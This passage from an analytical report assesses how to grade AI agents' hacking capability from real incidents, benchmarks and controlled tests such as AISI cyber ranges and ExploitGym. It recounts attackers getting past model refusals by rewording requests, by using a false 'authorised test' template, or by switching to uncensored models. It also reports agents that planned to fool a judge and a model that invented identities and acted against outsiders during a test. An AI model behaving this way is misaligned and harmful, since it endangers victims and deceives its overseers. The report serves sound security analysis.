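Talos concludes that a user's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices got malicious tools that technically worked but that they could do little to improve. Advanced users built effective attack platforms or found a series of zero-days.

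The email sender relied on the AI for most of the programming skill but supplied much of the judgement about whether the program worked. He often told the AI only what he wanted, and it wrote the code and ran the server. But he understood email well enough to notice when the statistics were implausible, and he made the AI investigate. The AI then spent much of its time repairing faults that its own earlier changes had introduced.

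In the mining case, AI was present throughout the attacker's servers, but Talos found no conversation linking it directly to the mining tools. An analyst who credited the model with the whole operation because it was installed there would be guessing. The amount of activity is also a poor measure of capability. In a case that may have been legitimate security testing, an agent tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website without a successful login.

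Talos's conclusion convincingly describes these cases, but it doesn't measure how much skill matters. The analysts inferred users' skill partly from the quality of what those users produced, so a user whose project failed would tend to look less skilled. Attackers who expose their files by mistake may also differ from those who don't.

#### A low-skilled attacker with 14 victims

The attacker in the OALABS study is hard to reconcile with the view that results depend mostly on the user. His agents breached at least 14 companies. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes OALABS's finding that he often gave only vague instructions. One prompt was just "recon this". From instructions like these, Claude researched the exposed services, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, checked that it had access and collected the data.

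He used Claude Opus 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the best models when OALABS wrote its report. OALABS's evidence therefore puts the minimum capability of an older model with an ordinary coding harness fairly high. But the 14 breaches alone don't give a success rate, and the companies may have been unusually easy to enter. OALABS also found no confirmation that he made money from the stolen data, although Claude estimated its value and suggested ways to profit from it.

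This last point partly reconciles the two studies, because a model can get a novice into a weakly protected system and the novice may still not know what to do next. But according to Axios's summary, Talos found that novices struggled to get beyond building attack tools, so the 14 breaches are still more than one would expect from Talos's account.

Anthropic's September 2026 report goes further and states that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. One of its examples is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude models and stolen access keys to get into at least 14 of 42 tracked targets. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they show that an individual can now do this, but not that most individuals can. Working alone also doesn't prove that the hacktivist was unskilled. He built his own scanner and search platform with AI help,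 and even deciding to build them takes some understanding.

### Separating the operator's skill from the model's

A grader with the session logs can record who suggested each action in an attack, who carried it out, and who noticed when it failed. Several kinds of trace help, though each can mislead.

| Trace | What it is evidence of | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts | What the operator knew and asked for | Experts can be brief, and anyone can copy a prompt |
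| Corrections | The operator's ability to judge results | The operator may only be pasting an error message |
| Standing instructions and harness | Skill at organising the work | Somebody else, or a model, may have written them |
| Commands and their output | What the model did and whether it worked | A downloaded tool may have done the hard part |
| The model's summaries | What the model claimed | The model may exaggerate or invent results |
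| Times and rates of activity | When people and agents were active | Agents can run on a schedule |

Prompts are most useful for assigning credit when they contain a specific technical idea. A user who names the flaw and explains how to exploit it deserves most of the credit for finding it, but if the user only types "recon this" and the agent finds the flaw, the agent deserves most of it. *Mythos Buster*, flyingpenguin's commentary on the OALABS logs, includes a prompt in which the user asks whether an attacker had a chance of getting command-line access. A user who has to ask that probably did not design the attack.

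Clumsy prompts are stronger evidence of inexperience than polished prompts are of skill, because a reused template can sound professional whoever sends it. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, recovered transcripts from an operator who controlled several coding agents through a messaging app. The operator's typed prompts included a reusable template that falsely described the work as an authorised test.

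GTG-1002 built its own harness, which is evidence of skill. But attackers can now download public harnesses, such as PentAGI, that do much of the same work, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. A grader therefore also needs to find out where a harness came from before treating it as evidence of the operator's skill. If the harness supplied the plan, the grader shouldn't credit the model with planning.

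The timing of an attack can reveal human involvement that its commands don't. GTG-1002's agents made several requests per second at their peak, far too many for a person to type. Yet Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. The agents could have continued through the night, so the schedule suggests that the operation needed people at work to start or approve tasks.

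#### Refusals and changes of model

Some failures in a session log are refusals, which are evidence of a model's propensity, not its capability. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker whose model objected to looking for vulnerabilities in an app. He switched to an uncensored model, which proceeded quickly, and in at least one case his agent copied an app's database with more than 1,300 users. The log is no evidence that the uncensored model was better at hacking, because the first model refused to try. A grader should leave the first model's skill ungraded for that step.

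In the OALABS logs, by contrast, the models rarely refused. The logs show nine policy violations for Claude and one for Codex, and the attacker got round most of them by rewording the request. Rewording takes some skill, but it should count for little in a grade of his hacking, because his excuse of authorised testing was simple and security professionals use the same words every day.

#### When the log cannot settle the credit

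The French-speaking hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites, to create administrator accounts on at least four sites. Under the Defense Science Board's test, finding a new flaw would put an attacker in Tier III. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist developed and debugged the exploit with Claude, but doesn't say which of them first found the flaw. Tier III is therefore a reasonable grade for the two working together, but it would be a mistake to give it to each of them separately.

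Even a full log, which might show who had the idea, would not show how much the attacker gained from using AI, because that depends on what they would have managed with a search engine, ordinary tools and more time. Anthropic calls this gain uplift. It judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and has to estimate what would have happened without AI. Grading the model's own capability does not require that estimate. If Claude found and exploited a flaw after a vague request, it was capable of doing so, even if the person who asked could have done the same by hand.

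## What collections of incident reports can and cannot show

A single intrusion may succeed because of luck or a careless victim. Across hundreds of cases, these accidents should partly cancel out, and an analyst can also look for trends. But the public record is a poor sample of what attackers do with AI, because it includes an attack only if somebody notices it, recognises the AI's part in it and decides to publish.

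### A dataset of 289 attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset by the security writer Daniel Miessler, had 289 entries on 17 November 2026, the earliest from 2023. Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has written about, and in which AI use is at least a credible suspicion. Miessler grades the evidence that the attacker used AI:

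- **Confirmed (146 entries).** An AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI, and has evidence such as provider telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model.
- **Strong (110 entries).** A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from what the attacker left behind, such as code that a model seems to have written.
- **Suspected (33 entries).** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim.

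These grades do not measure how well the AI performed. A deepfake video call at the engineering firm Arup in January 2024 counts as confirmed, but it is not evidence that AI can break into a network. All five entries for 2023 involve impersonation, such as a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping. An analyst grading hacking skill has to exclude such cases first.

Miessler also sorts the entries by how much of the attack the AI ran. The AI assisted a human in 197 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67 and was fully autonomous in 25. The table counts the last two groups together as attacks in which AI did the attack work.

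| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The number of entries would grow if attackers used AI more, if investigators got better at recognising it, or if the press got more interested. The share is somewhat more informative, since extra attention ought to add entries of every kind. It could still mislead, because a criminal using a chatbot to polish an email is probably less newsworthy now than in 2024, while an autonomous attack is still news. But a rise from none of 27 to 79 of 177 is hard to explain by editors' choices alone, and it fits what agents do in captured session logs. The upward trend is probably real, but the percentages depend too much on what publishers choose to cover to extrapolate from them.

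About four in five entries in Miessler (2026), *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, have no second account that could expose a mistake. Only 57 have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one, and Miessler knows of the other 31 only through an incident database. In the Hugging Face intrusion, it took further sets of records to correct such mistakes about the number of agents and their likely motive. Miessler acknowledges having "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong" and asks for corrections.

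A bigger database would not necessarily help. MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which covers many kinds of AI harm, uses a language model to classify reports that people voluntarily submitted to a public database. MIT warns that the reports vary in quality, reliability and depth. Classifying the reports in more detail also wouldn't reveal incidents that nobody submitted.

### Evidence of skill in the detailed reports

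Some security firms publish enough detail to grade particular skills, such as recovery from failure. Some of the best evidence for that skill comes from Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 followed more than ten such campaigns between July and September 2026.

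In one incident, an agent tried five ways of gaining privileges in sequence and compiled its own exploit code on the target when ready-made programs failed. Another agent failed to steal cloud credentials by one method, then succeeded with a second. A working penetration tester would do much the same, so "competent" is a fair grade for recovering from failure. The agents relied on familiar open-source tools and publicly known flaws, which puts them no higher than Tier II on the Defense Science Board's scale.

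The campaigns provide no evidence that the agents could break in on their own. In each one, the attacker got into a vulnerable web application and planted a web shell, a hidden page that passes commands to the server, before the agent took over. People also set the goals, for example by telling the agent to target a payment system.

Unit 42 measured a median gap between commands of 1.4 seconds when an agent was in control and 23.9 seconds when a human was. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity. Such speed is weak evidence of skill, since an ordinary script can be even faster. Speed may also reduce stealth. One agent placed web shells in more than 40 locations on a Windows server within half an hour, when a careful human would probably have wanted only a few.

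An attack that the Israeli security company Sygnia investigated was fast in a different way, because a lone extortionist used AI to search for credentials, create backdoors, copy databases and disrupt services all at the same time (Muncaster, 2026, *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*). The attack took 72 hours, and Sygnia thinks it would otherwise have taken weeks.

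That estimate depends on how skilled a human Sygnia had in mind. The victim also had gaps in its monitoring, identity controls and preparation for incidents, so the same agents might have needed much longer elsewhere. Muncaster refers to "AI-assisted or agentic workflows", so it is unclear how many of the decisions were made by the attacker rather than the AI.

#### Autonomy without much skill

TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, found exposed servers belonging to three attackers, who each divided the work differently. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the first attacker used CyberStrikeAI, a public tool that split the work among 44 agents. Over a short period in October 2026, the agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, most of them in Japan, and wrote a report on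 each in the same format.

The second attacker led the work personally and used a language model to speed up planning and tool development. In one intrusion, the attacker stole land records and emails through a server that still had its default password. The third used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI describes this attacker as experienced, with at least six campaigns between January and October.

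In these three cases, the most automated operation was not obviously the most skilled. The uniform reports are evidence of how well designed CyberStrikeAI is, and testing 19 organisations for weaknesses is not the same as breaking into them. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason not to treat the 25 fully autonomous entries in Miessler's dataset as the 25 most capable attackers.

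Public tools make this confusion more likely. Miessler also tracks 154 open-source harnesses for offensive AI agents and has found 14 of them in real attacks by 26 groups. The other 140 may be unused, or investigators may not have recognised them.

#### An operation with many failures

The security company Acronis investigated a lone operator in Taiwan who built BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that the operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical and personal data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that organisations in three countries lost data.

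Acronis recorded many cases of agents failing, inventing facts and flooding the operator with information. The operator had told the agents not to bother him, and they passed over some potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they judged them out of scope. An analyst who looked only at the stolen dispatch records would miss all of this.

The failures had different causes, and not all of them belong in a capability grade. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities, so the operator fell back on local models that no longer refused. These were less effective and short of computing power. BOSSAI deserves a low grade for judgement and accuracy, but that grade applies mainly to the local models. The commercial models' refusals belong under propensity, and Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter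 of authorisation would have overcome them.

#### What the reporting firms sell

All four firms sell security products or services. Dekel and Fakterman's report lists 15 of Palo Alto Networks' products or services beside its title. A vendor has reason to describe AI attacks as fast and frightening, but also to stress that they use familiar techniques, which its products already detect. The conclusion that attacks use "familiar techniques at a new speed" therefore suits the firms' commercial interests.

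This conclusion may well still be true. Sygnia reached it from a victim's cloud systems, and TrendAI reached a similar one from attackers' own servers, writing that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". Acronis's account of the agents' failures is more credible than most of its report, because a company that sells protection has little to gain from making an attacker look ineffective.

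Attackers' own claims are the weakest evidence. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* covers another Unit 42 investigation, in which the attacker boasted during ransom negotiations of using frontier models. Such a boast may frighten the victim into paying, and on its own would get only a "suspected" grade from Miessler. Unit 42 also found signs of several agents working in parallel and files used to pass information between their sessions, which makes the claim much more plausible. It counted more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, none especially novel. This is more than the 30 in the GTG-1002 campaign, but the count is no better as a measure of skill.

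### How selection distorts the record

Successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to become public. A company that loses data may have to disclose the breach, while one that blocks an intruder may not know that an AI was involved or may see nothing worth reporting. Even a modest difference in reporting rates can make AI agents look much more successful than they are.

Suppose that 5% of attempted intrusions succeed, and that somebody reports half of the successes but only 1% of the failures. Of 10,000 attempts, 500 succeed and 9,500 fail, so the reports cover 250 successes and 95 failures. About 72% of the reported attempts are successes, and a reader who took that as the true success rate would overestimate it more than fourteenfold.

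In general, if *s* is the true success rate, *a* the chance that a success gets into the record and *b* the chance that a failure does, then:

share of successes in the record = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The table varies the assumptions while keeping *a* at 50%.

| True success rate | Failures reported | Successes among reported attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 96% |
| 5% | 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% |
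| 1% | 1% | 34% |
| 20% | 1% | 93% |

Two of the rows give 34%, although the attackers in one succeed five times as often as those in the other. An analyst with only the published reports couldn't tell these situations apart. An analyst who also knew the two reporting rates could use the formula to correct for this, but nobody has good estimates of those rates for AI-driven attacks.

Trends have a similar problem, because agents make it easy to attempt many attacks. Suppose that in the following year attackers make 50,000 attempts and only 2% succeed. Of those 1,000 successes, 500 would become public, twice as many as before. Anyone judging by the headlines would think the agents had improved, even though each attempt had become less likely to work.

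A few reports count targets as well as breaches. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) describes 25 operations that people ran with AI help in August and September 2026, against at least 19 organisations. Unit 42 found unauthorised access or data retrieval at 10 of them. That is a rate of 53%, but Unit 42 couldn't link every operation to a specific target, so there may have been more targets and a lower rate. The rate also measures the operators and their tools together.

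Some collections leave out failures by definition. Ezell and colleagues quote the OECD, which defines an AI "incident" as an event that leads to harm. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard", which would cover many failed break-ins. Miessler's rule is broader, and the dataset includes unsuccessful attempts to impersonate the chief executives of Ferrari and LastPass. But a failed login among thousands usually goes unnoticed, whereas someone who gets a call from a fake chief executive can describe it to a journalist.

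Incident reports can establish a floor on an agent's capability even when failures go unreported. One well-documented report of an agent gaining control of a server shows that the agent could do it, however many other attempts failed. Estimating how reliably it could do so requires knowing about the failures too, because the reports can be identical for an agent that succeeds once in two tries and one that succeeds once in 5,000.

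#### Why careless attackers are easier to count

Investigators often recognise AI by the explanatory text it leaves behind. Trent (2026), in *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts*, cites JadePuffer, a ransomware operation in which the recovered code contained long explanations of why the agent preferred certain databases. People who write malware rarely include such explanations. In the campaigns Unit 42 reported, the agents always organised their commands under descriptive headings, and in more than half they also left notes on their reasoning in the scripts.

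Trent calls such traces increasingly reliable signals of an autonomous agent. That seems right when they are present, but their absence is weak evidence that a human carried out the attack. An attacker who leaves fewer traces may be recorded as human, or not recorded at all. And if Unit 42 used the headings to find its campaigns, we would expect every campaign to have them.

Published cases are especially unreliable for grading operational security because careful attackers are less likely to appear in them. Cases from servers left open, like TrendAI's three, add to the problem. For skills such as lateral movement, the direction of the error is less clear, because successful attackers get more attention but the careful ones get less.

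### Incidents inside tests

When an agent attacks a real system during a test, the evaluator normally has a record of every run, including those in which nothing went wrong, so these incidents are more informative than their small number suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes one such case, from UK AISI's July 2026 tests. The security team first noticed data leaving a testing system through the Tor anonymity network. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the same challenge to see how often agents had acted against outsiders.

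Without those runs, we would have only one alarming story about a model that invented identities to get malicious code accepted. One failed attempt can't establish a trend, although Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, took the disclosure as a sign that agents are learning fast. Comparing how often older and newer models manage the same step could show whether they are.

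Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs count as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35%. That interval is wide, but none of the four security firms' reports could support even an estimate this imprecise. The 21% figure estimates propensity under the test's conditions. An evaluator could estimate capability from the same logs by counting how many agents tried a particular step and how many succeeded.

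The total of 122 runs covers several models, so it isn't enough to compare them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two of the 19 actions, but calculating its rate requires knowing how many of the runs were Sol's. Researchers can also repeat an incident from a test with other models, and in simulated replications Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from several companies. Published attacks rarely allow this comparison because the victims and operators differ each time.

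A test can also fill gaps in a skill profile. The Hugging Face logs contained almost no evidence about deceiving people, because the agents decided against it. Mythos 5 did try to deceive the maintainer, who turned it down. That one failure is some evidence of its skill at deception, but not enough for a grade. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI calls the episode a serious incident although it caused no real-world harm, so a collection limited to harmful events would have left it out.

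Anthropic's search of its own records shows how hard it can be to count the relevant runs. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it reviewed transcripts it had overlooked from other tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. In its wider search of 481 million transcripts, an initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review.

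The search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but this is not a useful rate because many of the evaluations searched were unrelated to hacking. A grader would want the number of runs in which the model had both a hacking task and a route to a real system. The four incidents are also not fully independent, because they all happened in misconfigured tests built by the same outside partner. They are better evidence of how several Claude models behave in that situation than of how models behave in four different situations.

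Evaluators may have fewer incidents of this kind to learn from in future. In its October 2026 assessment, Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July but no longer is. This change is safer for the public, but it means evaluators will have to get the same evidence from simulations.

### What a report needs to support a grade

When an agent fails at a step, the grade depends on why. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training, standing instructions and the harness; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and available information; and cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or decides badly. In one of their examples, a programming agent can't fix a bug because the harness doesn't show it all the error messages, but a grader who saw only the failed repair would blame the model.

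BOSSAI's failures included all three kinds. The commercial models' refusals came mostly from how their developers had trained them, the shortage of computing power was part of the context, and the invented facts were cognitive errors. A report that gave only the number of failed attempts would not show which problems a better computer could solve.

Grading offensive capability requires details about the target and how the case came to light, in addition to the activity logs, system details and tool information that Ezell and colleagues ask for.

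| Detail | What a grader would use it for |
|---|---|
| Targets and attempts, including failures | Estimating how reliably the agent succeeds |
| Model version, harness, instructions and safeguards | Deciding what the grade applies to |
| Prompts and human interventions | Separating the operator's skill from the agent's |
| Commands with their outputs | Checking whether claimed successes were real |
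| Tools and their origin | Discounting borrowed work |
| Computing power and time used | Comparing the attack with a human team's effort |
| The target's defences | Judging how difficult each step was |
| How investigators found the attack and recognised AI | Judging which similar attacks they would have missed |

Published reports usually contain only some of the information needed to grade an agent. TrendAI doesn't know which models the attackers used, so readers can use its findings to grade the three operations but not any particular model. Sygnia's report gives more useful information about the victim's weaknesses than about who made the decisions.

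Publishing complete logs would be a bad idea, because they may contain the victim's data and a working method of attack. Ezell and colleagues deal with a similar problem by separating what a report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and give to investigators on request. For cyberattacks, a public report could describe what each step achieved and give the number of attempts, while trusted investigators check the commands.

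Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation and other safety-critical industries collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. The equivalent here would be a count of failed attempts, which is probably the easiest detail to add because it exposes neither the victim nor the technique. Some investigators already have much of the data needed for this count. For example, the servers TrendAI examined held target lists, results and command histories.

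## How incident evidence compares with benchmarks and controlled tests

Controlled tests provide a count of failures, which published incidents usually lack, but evaluators design the situation and may leave out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. Some evaluators give the agent a flaw and ask for an exploit, while others give it only a target, so their scores measure different abilities.

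### From a known flaw to a working attack

ExploitGym, the benchmark that the agents at Hugging Face were working on, covers one stage of an intrusion. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws its 898 tasks from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent doesn't have to find the flaw, because it gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours and one attempt. To succeed, it must retrieve the flag, and a second AI agent, acting as judge, must then conclude from the transcript that it used the intended flaw. The agents at Hugging Face wrongly believed they had to fool this judge.

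With standard defences off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, while no other model succeeded on more than 54. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Standard defences stopped most of these exploits, so an analyst who credits an agent with an exploit in a real incident should check which defences the target had.

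In other respects the scores are too low. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags, and GPT-5.5 another 90, through flaws other than the intended one. Wang and colleagues exclude these to compare models on the same flaw, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. In six-hour runs, Mythos Preview also kept solving new tasks well after two hours. Across all models and the longer runs, agents solved 239 different tasks.

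The developers' filters were off in these runs. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88% of cases. In the rest, the model got no further than reconnaissance.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range tests whether an agent can link the stages of an attack. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI study, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the other is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole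 attack. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains had not levelled off. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. The operator needed no technical skill to get this improvement, so the same model can earn a higher grade when its operator spends more on tokens.

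Newer models soon beat these results. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate range in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for the corporate range are roughly 31–83% for Mythos Preview and 11–60% for GPT-5.5, so we can't be sure which model was better. Both ranges were small, undefended networks, and the agent started with a foothold inside.

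AISI made its newest range, Zero Energy, much harder. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit its own path through a carefully designed company network where nobody planted one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

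AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models, with safeguards off, solved the range in every completed run. The table gives the figures Constantin reports.

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

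Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 75% on this network. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A grader should discount any step the error made easier, just as they would discount a step that relied on a publicly exposed password in a real incident.

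AISI also saw models build and repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Agents had apparently been doing this in real intrusions since at least July, so the evidence for this skill came from incidents first.

The low cost is a problem for scales that infer an attacker's level from its budget. RAND's second-lowest level, OC2, allows up to $10,000 per operation, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent less than $200. AISI has so far published results on the Zero Energy range only for OpenAI's models, so there are none for Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

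### Attacks on real products

The security testing company Irregular runs a test called FrontierCyber, in which models attack current, off-the-shelf software and devices that have no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on FrontierCyber, on the multi-stage attacks of CyScenarioBench, and on a set of narrower "Atomic" challenges.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
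|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser and an up-to-date phone. This is Tier III work on the Defense Science Board's scale. However, for the browser exploit, Irregular had turned off a protective layer that the model would otherwise also have had to get through.

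Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and they did not match the models' results very well. Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. An analyst who grades an incident by how hard each step would be for a human may similarly misjudge how hard it was for the agent.

Evasion is the one skill that barely improved. The agents at Hugging Face also had weak operational security, so both the test and the incident suggest that agents are poor at evasion. The test is better evidence of inability because its agents had a reason to stay hidden.

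### Why the scores do not share a scale

Combining all these results into one number would help show that something changed, but not that a model improved at exploiting flaws and stayed the same at evasion. A grader needs to know about both skills. The research group Epoch AI has a cyber version of its general capabilities index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) shows Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend on this index.

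*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) considers three measures: the number of exploits on ExploitGym, success rates on AISI's cyber tasks, and the length of the general software tasks that a model can complete. Siddik presents them side by side rather than merging them into one trend, because their units, tasks and harnesses differ. Siddik also warns that they do not estimate the probability of a real incident. This seems right even for an index that ranks models well, because that probability depends on much more than capability.

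### AI agents against professional penetration testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that falls between a controlled test and a real incident. Lin and colleagues let ten professionals and several AI agents attack a large university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines while people were using it. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours. Lin and colleagues also built one of the harnesses, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate module checks their findings.

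Each finding earned points for severity, from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw, and for technical complexity:

total score = sum over findings of (complexity + severity)

Complexity was the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got no exploitation points and was penalized a fifth of their value. The table shows seven of the 15 ranked entries.

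| Rank | Participant | Findings | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
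| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but the order near the top depends on the scoring weights. Ranked on complexity alone, it would have come third. The team that built ARTEMIS also chose the weights, but it published the formula and the scores, so anyone can try other weights.

Both versions of ARTEMIS submitted invalid findings, while eight of the professionals submitted none. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the site had sent it back to the login page. Claude made similar false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign, so this weakness has appeared in both a live exercise and a real attack.

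Lin and colleagues write that ARTEMIS could cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional.

The three GPT-5 entries give the most useful comparison between benchmarks and real networks. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 with ARTEMIS beat five professionals, while GPT-5 with CyAgent came last. The puzzles evidently didn't test whatever ARTEMIS adds, which Lin and colleagues believe is better planning and execution over long periods.

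Eight professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control web page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported lesser problems instead. However, both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that modern browsers can't open, while the humans gave up on it. When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. They infer that it could exploit the flaws but had trouble noticing them.

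The university's IT staff knew about the exercise and allowed suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes one or two weeks, and the sample was too small for statistical tests. The models date from 2025, so the ranking probably understates what agents can do now.

### Whether benchmarks had implied the Hugging Face intrusion

The day after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Epoch AI argued that the models' ability to carry it out should not have surprised anyone. The intrusion required at least three unknown flaws across the two companies' systems. In several benchmarks, frontier models had already found flaws in real software and turned flaws into exploits, and Irregular had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered zero-days. AISI had found that Sol and Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated corporate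 network, which would take human experts several working days. Epoch concluded that the models could be expected to carry out an attack of this kind with their safeguards off. It accepted that the details would have been hard to predict and treated the models' choice to attack as a separate matter.

This is convincing for the technical steps. The agents' strongest skill at Hugging Face was finding flaws, which is also what most of these benchmarks measure. But the evidence changed quickly. In late 2025, Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* still concluded that models could not manage a fully autonomous intrusion, because they lost track of the network, drifted from their plans and recovered poorly from dead ends. By July 2026, that assessment was badly out of date.

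The argument has some weak points. Epoch made it after the attack, and nobody had agreed beforehand which scores would indicate danger to a real company. The benchmark results were also for released models such as Sol, while about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. Sol scored modestly on the hardest tests, solving 15% of FrontierCyber's challenges and never completing Zero Energy in AISI's later test.

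Those scores are for agents working alone, and around 700 agents took part in the attack. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *p* of finding a way in, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

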